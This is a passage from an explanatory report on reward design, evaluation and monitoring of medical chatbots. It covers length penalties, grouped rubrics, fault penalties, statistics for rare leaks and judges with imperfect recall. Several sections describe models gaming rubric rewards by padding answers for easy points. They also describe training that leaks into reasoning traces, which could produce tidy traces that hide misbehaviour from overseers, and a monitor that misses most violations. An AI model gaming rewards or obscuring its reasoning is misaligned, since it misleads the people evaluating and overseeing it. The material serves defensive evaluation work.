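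But shorter answers are not necessarily better. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated the rubric training with half the maximum response length. Answers became 42% shorter, yet the score on the physicians' criteria barely rose, from 26.0 to 27.1. The model apparently still earned easy points at the expense of the main decision. A penalty per character might have worked somewhat better than this hard cap, but it still wouldn't determine which content the model dropped.

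The researchers also tried two indirect fixes. Changing the weights of the criteria did not help (25.3). Penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour restored the score, but only when the penalty was so strong that the model stopped learning.

### Negative and grouped criteria

A team can also penalize surplus content directly. Suppose the rubric in the example above had a criterion worth −5 points, or −25 on the 100-point scale, for material the question does not call for. If the optional paragraph had a 20% chance of triggering it, the expected loss would be 5 points on the 100-point scale, more than the expected gain of 3, even without a length penalty.

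*ConRub-Med* tested something close to this. Its rewards have three states, with negative credit for incorrect content instead of no credit. The usual two-state scoring produced higher rewards during training (0.780 to 0.802, against 0.751 to 0.753) but a lower average on medical tests (49.26, against 51.51). The model trained with three states and the study's other changes also wrote the shortest answers of the versions compared. The researchers think two-state scoring rewarded long answers for touching on more criteria, even when some of the added content was unsupported.

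This penalty applies to wrong statements, but many tangents are true. The rubric would still need a separate criterion against unrequested tests to remove the ultrasound from the cystitis answer.

A different approach is to score criteria in groups rather than one by one. ProRubric, the method proposed in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, sorts a checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a clinical decision, such as ruling out dangerous causes, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. An answer gets a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in that group. Each group also has a failure clause, which withholds the credit if, for instance, the answer delays urgent care.

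Grouping criteria changes how many points the optional paragraph adds. Suppose its criterion belongs to a group of four that earns 40 points only if all four are met, and the answer has an independent 50% chance of meeting each of the other three. The chance of meeting all three is 12.5%, so the paragraph adds 40 × 0.3 × 0.125 = 1.5 points on average instead of 3. If the chance for each of the others were 90%, the paragraph would add 8.7 points. The model therefore gains more by completing one part of the decision than by mentioning a little of everything.

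With ProRubric, recommending the unjustified high-risk test lowered the reward by 5.8 points. Qwen3-4B trained with ProRubric scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, compared with 26.0 when trained with the usual sum, and its HealthBench score was also higher (35.0 against 32.1). The reply to the parent of the feverish baby shrank to 5,300 characters and met both criteria. Having the judge read the original checklist as a whole and give a single score was simpler and worked about as well, with the model reaching 36.7.

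Neither version got back to the untrained model's 54.1. ProRubric's answers still averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training, because the rewards for the groups of criteria are added together and extra material can still earn points. A team that uses grouped criteria probably also needs a length penalty.

### Example answers and preference pairs

A developer can train the model to imitate good answers instead of using rewards. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the same model trained on example answers from the rubric dataset scored 66.3 on the physicians' criteria, well above both the untrained model and every version trained with a reward. However, a larger model trained the same way lost 12 points on a test of graduate-level science.

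Training examples have to be the right length, because the model also learns to copy their length. When Nagar and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to imitate short reference answers, its score on their hospital cases fell from about 75% to 52%. The model had learned to give one brief answer to questions that needed more.

Developers can filter preference data to keep only pairs in which the two answers are about equally long, or balance the set so that the shorter answer wins as often as the longer one. Length then no longer predicts which answer is preferred, so the reward model has to learn from other differences between the answers. None of the medical studies in this section tested either method, so the effect on clinical answers remains an open question.

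Matching removes a bias towards long answers but does not teach a model to be concise. To do that, a team could add pairs that differ only in surplus text, such as the good cystitis answer with and without the ultrasound, and mark the shorter answer as better. It should add about as many pairs in which the shorter answer lacks something essential, such as the bleeding warning for the patient on apixaban, and mark the longer one as better. Without these, the model could learn to always prefer the shorter answer.

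### Penalties for named faults

A penalty can also target specific faults rather than length. Wang and colleagues penalized the four faults in PatternEval. They first trained a model called PatternRM to detect the faults, because using a large commercial model to judge every training answer would be slow and expensive.

PatternRM was built by training an open model with 27 billion parameters on responses labeled for the four faults. Three large models labeled each of 90,000 responses, and the training set included only the 52,344 on which all three agreed completely, with some repeated for balance. PatternRM takes only the text of a response as input, not the accompanying image.

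The second stage, PatternRL, combines PatternRM's labels with a check of whether the answer is correct. A correct answer starts with a reward of 1 and a wrong one with 0. Leaked reasoning and repetition cost 0.05 each, and contradictions and empty analysis cost 0.02 each, up to a total of 0.1. PatternRM checks a random 60% of answers to save computing time. The final reward can't fall below 0, so:

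- a correct answer with no detected faults gets 1;
- a correct answer with a detected leak gets 0.95;
- a correct answer with all four faults gets 0.9, because of the cap;
- a wrong answer gets 0, however tidy it is.

The model therefore never gains by giving up a correct answer for a tidy one. Small penalties still affect training because GRPO compares answers to the same question. If all eight answers are correct, they differ only in their faults, and a penalty of even 0.05 can determine which ones training favours.

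Wang and colleagues applied this to two open models that accept images, Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B, using 44,200 questions on mathematics, logic and documents. The table gives the results in non-thinking mode on PatternEval.

| Model and training | Any of the four faults | Leaked reasoning | Repetition | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 44.2% | 25.8% | 33.0% | 45.7% |
| 4B, correctness only | 51.6% | 33.8% | 43.8% | 48.1% |
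| 4B, PatternRL | 38.5% | 24.5% | 18.8% | 47.3% |
| 8B, before training | 36.8% | 23.4% | 25.3% | 49.4% |
| 8B, correctness only | 44.3% | 31.5% | 36.3% | 50.6% |
| 8B, PatternRL | 30.0% | 17.2% | 15.2% | 50.7% |

Compared with correctness-only training, PatternRL cut the share of faulty answers by 13.08 percentage points in the smaller model and 14.35 in the larger. Accuracy changed by less than one point in both. About half of each reduction comes from avoiding the faulty answers that correctness-only training adds. Compared with the untrained models, PatternRL cut the share by 5.8 and 6.8 points, and leaked reasoning in the smaller model hardly changed.

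The loss of accuracy was larger on ten other benchmarks, where the smaller model scored on average 1.87 points lower with PatternRL than with correctness-only training, and the larger model 0.70 points lower. Wang and colleagues suggest that a small model sometimes needs to write out its exploration and corrections to find the answer, and that the penalty discourages this. If so, thinking mode would be a better remedy for such a model, because it could do this work outside the answer.

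The results come from a single training run. The judge that scored PatternEval was also one of the three models that labelled PatternRM's training data, so PatternRL may partly have learned to match that judge's preferences. Roughly a third of non-thinking answers still had a fault. Wang and colleagues conclude that a light penalty at the end of training can't fully remove patterns learned earlier, and that developers should also clean the data used in earlier stages.

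Nobody appears to have tried PatternRL on clinical questions, but its design could be adapted to them. A medical team could replace the correctness check with a list of essential content and safety requirements, and subtract small penalties for leaked reasoning, repetition and unrequested tests only from answers that pass. This reward would still not control length directly, because the PatternEval judge is instructed not to treat a long or detailed answer as a fault in itself.

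### Two medical rubrics used as rewards

Two studies trained models on medical rubrics and reported answer length, with very different results. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) wanted to avoid writing a new rubric for every question. They condensed HealthBench's many specific criteria for health data tasks, such as writing clinical notes, into 29 general ones. For each prompt, a model selects the relevant criteria, about 11 or 12 on average. The answer gains a point for each good property and loses one for each bad one, and the reward is the average of these points.

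Under Criterion 10, a response should not be long, redundant or verbose, or contain unnecessary information or jargon. The researchers compared the length of final answers under different rewards.

| Reward used in training | Average final answer |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 683 tokens |
| Five fixed, general criteria | 601 tokens |
| Physicians' own rubric for each conversation | 425 tokens |
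| Health-SCORE | 364 tokens |

Health-SCORE nearly halved answer length, while scores on physicians' rubrics improved. Criterion 10 may have helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the physicians' rubrics also made answers much shorter. The type of task probably matters too. A clinical note should contain only what the record supports, and several criteria penalise invented details, so a model can gain points by writing less.

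Nagar and colleagues split each patient's record from real hospital admissions at a point in time, asked the model what to do next, and wrote a rubric for each case using what the hospital team did afterwards. The training reward combined the rubric score with points for correctly separating the reasoning trace from the answer, and it had no term for length.

The resulting model scored 84.9% on these rubrics, ahead of GPT-5's 77.8%. Its biggest lead was in completeness (80.9% to 59.6%), while GPT-5 did better on communication (93.8% to 90.5%). The researchers attribute the model's much longer answers to the rubric, which encouraged it to list every clinical step. They compared the length of its answers with GPT-5's but not with the original Qwen model's, so the figures do not show how much of the extra text came from training.

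The physicians who reviewed the answers also reported leaked internal monologue and tangents beyond the question. The points for correct formatting did not prevent this, presumably because they depend on whether the markers are in place, not on what the model writes after them. In some comments, surgeons defended exhaustive answers, arguing that missing something is negligence. The family physicians wanted the answer first and objected to exhaustive workups because resources are limited. A hospital that trains one model for both groups would have to choose between their preferences or let the user set the level of detail.

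Health-SCORE shows that training with a medical rubric as the reward need not produce long answers. CLR-voyance shows that a model can get a strong clinical score while writing very long ones. The studies differ in task, model and rubric, so comparing them can't show how much difference a criterion against verbosity makes. The missing experiment is to train the same model twice, changing only whether the rubric includes that criterion.

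### Lost warnings and terse answers

Pressure to write less can also remove useful sentences. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the user asked the model to turn a few facts about a child's ear infection into a standard clinical note. The original model invented examination findings, such as a bulging eardrum. The trained model left them out, and its score rose from −0.25 to 0.82. But it also left out the original model's advice to watch for worsening symptoms and seek immediate care if they appeared.

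The shorter note is defensible here because the user asked for a new format and the facts provided did not include that advice. Adding it could misrepresent what the paediatrician had said. But if a parent had asked the model what to do about the ear infection, the same omission could be dangerous. A team that trains a model on one kind of task should check that it still gives warnings on others.

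Health-SCORE's training reward weights its 11 or 12 selected criteria equally, so an answer loses as much reward for being verbose as for failing to identify a contraindication. A safer reward would give essential warnings far more weight than brevity, or apply the length penalty only to answers that contain those warnings.

A model can also meet a length target without making its answers easier to read. If the penalty counts characters, "nitro 100 bd 5/7" (an invented example) incurs a smaller penalty than a full sentence about nitrofurantoin, but it relies on abbreviations and does not name the form of the drug. Giving no extra reward for shortening an answer below a set length removes most of the incentive to write like this. A grading criterion for plain, complete wording would help reduce the remaining incentive.

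### Keeping the reasoning trace out of the reward

These penalties should apply only to the final answer. Penalizing "wait" in the reasoning trace would discourage checks that may help the model get the dose right. It could also teach the model to write tidy traces without changing how it reaches its answers. Developers read traces for signs that a model is misbehaving or exploiting its tests, and a trace written to score well is poor evidence of either.

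Keeping the trace away from the grader is difficult. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three cases that Anthropic had disclosed. In the latest, a technical error exposed the traces of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward in about 8% of training episodes, and the same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, separate error had exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's traces near the end of its training. Claude Opus 4's traces were also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this.

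A medical team could make the same mistake if its parser treated an unfinished reasoning trace as the answer, because the grader would penalise the model for reasoning. Yang and colleagues gave their judge only the text after the marker that closes the trace. A training system should also set unfinished outputs aside instead of grading them as answers.

Separating the trace from the answer does not protect the trace completely, because the same model writes both. Redwood Research suspects that the accidents affected Anthropic's traces less than ordinary training on outputs did, since the model does not sharply distinguish traces from outputs. Yang and colleagues' results are consistent with some spillover. The average trace shrank from 536 tokens to 422 even though their reward did not depend on the trace, but some of that decrease may reflect more efficient reasoning.

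Redwood suggests that someone read 100 random samples of exactly what the grader receives, which would catch the larger errors. If 8% of samples contained traces, the chance of seeing none in 100 would be about 1 in 4,000. But the reader would almost certainly miss an error affecting fewer than 1 sample in 10,000, like the earlier one in Opus 4.6. For such rare errors, Redwood proposes an automatic test that changes the trace, keeps the answer the same, and checks whether the reward changes.

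## Testing a system before release and in use

A change to a prompt, setting or training reward can fix one fault and introduce another, and a benchmark score may not show that this has happened. Few organisations publish how they test for this, but Duke Health in North Carolina does. Its innovation institute, DIHI, runs Scout, a language-model tool that answers clinicians' questions about a patient's record. DIHI's *Playbook Appendix of Tools* gives reviewers separate scales from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and relevance. Omissions lower the completeness score, while extraneous content and buried findings lower the relevance score. One sample rubric also requires a summary to have fewer than 125 words.

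Reviewers record safety separately and leave it out of the average score. If a single output could plausibly cause serious harm, the team does not advance the task until it has found and fixed the cause.

*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the checks a hospital requires before more people can use a saved prompt. The clinician who writes the prompt checks every output herself. Before about five people can use it, it must succeed more than 85% of the time on all three scales, across at least five patients. Before about 20 people can use it, the team must evaluate at least 30 runs and also check them for safety.

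Nobody has independently validated these thresholds. They should catch common faults, but a system that fails one run in ten could still produce 30 clean runs. Scout doesn't diagnose or recommend treatment, so a chatbot that advises patients needs a larger test. No regulator appears to have set a standard for length, tangents or leaked reasoning in language-model answers to clinical questions.

### A test procedure

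A team could extend Duke's approach to a medical chatbot as follows. The numbers are suggestions, and no study has tested the procedure as a whole.

1. Draw about 600 questions from real use, covering the main question types, readers and languages. Remove personal details, and keep the questions away from anyone who writes prompts or training data.
2. Before anyone sees an answer, have clinicians list what each one must contain and which omissions would be serious.
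3. Ask each question five times in every mode that users can reach, through the live interface. Record the model version, system prompt, settings and date.
4. For each answer, record length, leaked reasoning, tangents and omissions separately. Count unrequested tests and referrals on their own.
5. Have two clinicians judge a random subset without knowing which version wrote each answer.
6. Test the current version twice and compare the two sets of results.
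7. Compare the new version with the current one on the same questions, using limits set in advance.

The sample should include extra questions for which a short answer could be dangerous, such as the one about ibuprofen and apixaban. The team should report the results for these questions separately, because otherwise the overall rates will not describe normal use.

Testing the live interface matters because the website and the API can give different answers, and because some leaks come from the application rather than the model. *Testing the Black Box* (2026) lists browser-like access and frequent model updates among the obstacles to independent testing of consumer health chatbots, but a team testing its own product doesn't have the access problem.

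A change in a model's behaviour can be nearly invisible in one mode and plain in another, so every mode needs its own test. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then asked it about other matters, such as whether it would accept being shut down. With reasoning on, the model behaved like one trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. The experiment did not cover length or scope.

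Clinicians have to judge some answers because plausible mistakes are hard for anyone else to see. At Duke, clinicians testing a discharge-summary task found that the model sometimes misread how doses were described and added up the doses incorrectly. Only reviewers who knew how doctors write such notes could spot the error. The team changed the prompt so that the model copied medication details word for word and did no dose calculations.

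Step 6, which Kaplan calls a null test, compares two runs of the same version. If their rates of tangents differ by two percentage points, a two-point difference between versions is little evidence that the versions themselves differ.

### How many answers are enough

Suppose a team checks 300 independent answers and finds no leaks. If the true leak rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean answers would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. At that rate, 100,000 answers could still contain about 1,000 leaks.

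A quick way to calculate this limit is to divide 3 by the number of answers. Drug-safety specialists use the same "rule of three" for side effects that did not occur in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

| Answers checked, none with a leak | Highest rate still plausible | Leaks in 100,000 answers at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 10,000 |
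| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

If the team finds one leak, the number of answers needed to show a leak rate below 0.1% rises to about 4,700. The rule also applies to subgroups, so if only 300 of 3,000 clean answers were in Spanish, the leak rate for Spanish speakers could still be 1%.

The calculation assumes that the answers are independent, but repeated answers to the same question are not, because a question that provokes one leak is more likely to provoke another. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of runs per question and r measures how alike the runs are, from 0 to 1. With 600 questions, five runs each and an assumed r of 0.3, the 3,000 answers carry about as much information as 1,360 independent ones. If none of them leaked, the rate could still be 0.22%.

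According to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing model evaluations, a margin of error that accounts for repeated questions can be more than three times the one researchers usually report. Tripling the margin has the same effect as discarding eight-ninths of the sample. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for calculating the correct margin and for choosing a sample size in advance.

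Repeated runs are still useful for checking whether a required warning appears every time. But to show a very low leak rate, a team should add a few thousand new questions and ask each one once. The team doesn't have to list the required content for those questions, because a reader can usually recognise leaked reasoning without knowing what a complete answer would contain.

### Detecting leaks automatically

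Few teams will want to read thousands of answers to find a handful of leaks, so they use another model as a judge. Finding no leaks is reassuring only if the judge is good at detecting them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes the same point about drug trials, where the meaning of a report of no adverse effects depends on how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

Wang and colleagues tested candidate judges for PatternEval on 2,500 human-labelled responses. One judge, Hy3, had a precision of 98.7% for leaked reasoning, so nearly all the responses it flagged contained a leak. Its recall was 83.0%, so it missed about one leak in six. The other judges did somewhat better on a measure that combines precision and recall.

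That precision would be lower for a chatbot that rarely leaks reasoning. The researchers chose the responses so that about 70% seemed to have at least one of PatternEval's four faults. If half of the 2,500 responses contained leaked reasoning, Hy3 would have caught about 1,038 of the 1,250 leaks and wrongly flagged about 14 of the other 1,250 responses, a false positive rate of 1.1%. The table applies those error rates to 100,000 answers.

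| Answers that contain a leak | Leaks caught | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41,500 | 547 | 98.7% |
| 10% | 8,300 | 984 | 89% |
| 1% | 830 | 1,082 | 43% |
| 0.1% | 83 | 1,092 | 7% |

The judge is equally good in every row. As leaks become rarer, there are fewer for it to catch, while the number of clean answers it can wrongly flag hardly changes. At a leak rate of 0.1%, only 1 flag in 14 (7%) is correct. That figure depends on the assumed share of leaks in the labelled set. It would be 15% if leaks made up 30% of the set, and 3% if they made up 70%.

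Even with a far better judge, many detections are wrong when violations are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates how often users see banned content. When one item in 1,000 breaks a rule, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections wrong.

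A team can correct the flagged share with a formula that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives in an equivalent form:

true rate = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

In the bottom row of the table, the judge flags 1.175% of answers and has a false positive rate of 1.093%, so the formula returns the true rate of 0.1%. But if the false positive rate were really 1.0%, the formula would return 0.21% for the same share of flagged answers, more than twice as high. When leaks are rare, the result depends almost entirely on the false positive rate, which the team can only estimate.

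Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, build this uncertainty into a pass mark. A team using their method first chooses the leak rate it will tolerate, such as 1% of answers. At that rate, a judge with the error rates above would flag 1.9% of answers. The pass mark must be lower than this to allow for chance in the test and in the estimates of the judge's errors. With 10,000 judged answers and the 2,500 labelled responses, it is about 1.4%.

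For a tolerance of 0.1%, the pass mark would be about 0.7% of answers flagged. The judge flags a larger share of clean answers than that, so a system that never leaked would still fail. People therefore have to check the flags. With a judge recall of 83%, the team would need about 3,600 independent answers instead of 3,000, and someone would have to read about 40 flagged ones. If every flag proved false, the team could conclude that the leak rate was below about 0.1%.

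This conclusion relies on the recall figure, which came from non-medical, image-based questions. The team should measure recall on its own leaks, including mild ones, and repeat the measurement whenever the judge or the chatbot changes. Otherwise it could overlook a recall as low as the one reported in *Catching One in Five* (2026), where a judge monitoring chatbots that handle transactions had a recall of only about 20%. In one setting that judge flagged nothing, and a true rate can't be calculated from zero flags.

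The judge should preferably come from a different model family than the chatbot. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), which covers 49 studies, warns that models trained on similar text have the same knowledge gaps. These shared gaps matter more for omissions than for leaks, because a judge that lacks information about a drug interaction cannot detect that the warning is missing.

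### Choosing between two versions

Suppose the test compares two hypothetical versions of a chatbot. Each version answers every question once, and clinicians review all the answers. The table gives the results.

| Result on 600 questions | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 80 words | 190 words |
| Confirmed leaks | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy (out of 10) | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Completeness (out of 10) | 8.1 | 9.3 |
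| Relevance (out of 10) | 9.3 | 8.1 |
| **Average of the three scores** | **8.9** | **8.9** |
| Answers with a serious omission | 15 (2.5%) | 5 (0.8%) |
| Answers with an unrequested test or referral | 30 (5%) | 102 (17%) |

Both versions have the same average score, although they would fail patients in different ways. Adjusting the scores for length would rank A higher, the version that leaves out more essential content.

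With so few serious omissions, the team should check whether the difference could be due to chance. Because both versions answered the same questions, the team can set aside those on which they had the same result. Both versions made a serious omission on three questions, only A did on 12, and only B did on two. If the versions were equally likely to make a serious omission, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur about 1.3% of the time, so the difference is probably real.

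Over 100,000 answers, A would produce about 1,700 more serious omissions than B, and B would produce 12,000 more unrequested tests and referrals. Choosing A makes sense only if the team considers a serious omission less than about seven times as bad as an unrequested test or referral. That would be hard to defend if the omission were a bleeding warning and the test an ultrasound.

B is therefore the better starting point, but neither version is ready for patients. Five serious omissions would stop a rollout under Duke's safety rule. The team should find out why B omitted those items, add an instruction against unrequested tests, and test the revised version on new questions. Only telling B to be shorter could make its answers like A's.

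The team might also compare results by who asked the questions. Suppose 14 of A's 15 serious omissions were in answers to patients, and the other was in an answer to one of 300 clinicians' questions. The true rate for clinicians could plausibly be as high as 1.6%, so the team would need to test more of their questions before relying on the difference to judge A safe enough for them.

Good average results have also hidden harmful advice in real clinics. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a study of an AI adviser in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics. The adviser's guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but it made actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters. In nearly a third of these problems, it omitted a critical diagnosis. Clinicians followed the harmful advice at least partly in 59% of those cases, although follow-up found no resulting harm to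 patients.

### After release

A new version should go to a small share of users first. Anthropic now plans gradual rollouts and trial periods for changes that might make its coding tool less capable, after its own tests initially failed to reproduce problems users had reported. Three changes had affected different users at different times, and the company at first found the complaints hard to tell from normal variation. Anthropic also wants more of its staff to use exactly the version the public gets.

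Software can check every live answer for reasoning markers and typical self-talk. The instructions for the PatternEval judge include useful phrases to search for, such as "let me check", "wait, let me reconsider" and "my preliminary judgment is". Since phrase searches miss some leaks, the team should also send a random sample of answers to a model judge and have people read what it flags. If the judge will later be allowed to withhold answers, the team can first run it in what *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) calls "silent mode", where it judges real cases without affecting them.

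The team should also rerun its fixed questions regularly, because providers sometimes update a model without changing its name. A single rerun can reveal a small change in average length. If the change per question has a standard deviation of 60 words, the average change over 600 questions has a margin of error of about five words. A similar change in live traffic could just mean that people had started asking harder questions. If length changes on the fixed set, the team should check for omissions and tangents before rewriting the prompt, since longer answers may contain warnings that were missing before.

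A sudden rise in flagged leaks may come from the judge rather than the chatbot. After an alert at Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues first have the labeling model label the same items again, and experts review the items that most influence the estimate. A medical team could run the same checks within hours and, if the flagged answers look dangerous, return to the previous version of the chatbot in the meantime.

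User complaints are a poor substitute for sampling. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) studied a language-model tool in the health-record system of an academic medical centre. Users gave a thumbs up or down in 1,196 of 74,729 interactions, or 1.6%. If one answer in 1,000 had contained leaked reasoning, and users had rated those answers as rarely as the rest, the roughly 75 leaks would have received about one rating. Residents used the tool often but gave little feedback, while nurses gave much more, so the ratings also over-represented some users.

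Ratings alone don't identify the fault either, because users may reject a correct answer for its style, so the feedback form should offer choices such as "too long", "off the subject", "missing something" and "shows its working". Duke replaced informal messages with a structured reporting form because sorting problems through messages had become too slow as more people used Scout. Duke also logs every use of a saved prompt along with the response, so the team can find the people a defect may have affected.

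Those logs hold patients' questions as well as the model's raw output, so they are a privacy risk. Duke tells users that it logs their activity, keeps the data behind its own firewall, and has an agreement that the company hosting the model will not retain any of it. Yeh and colleagues used a model to classify users' prompts without giving it the patient's chart or Scout's response.

A judge that checks for leaked reasoning needs the text of the answer, but usually not the patient's name or record. For most answers, a team can store only the length, the model version and the check results. It can keep the full text of flagged answers and of a random sample, restrict who may read it, and delete it on a fixed date.
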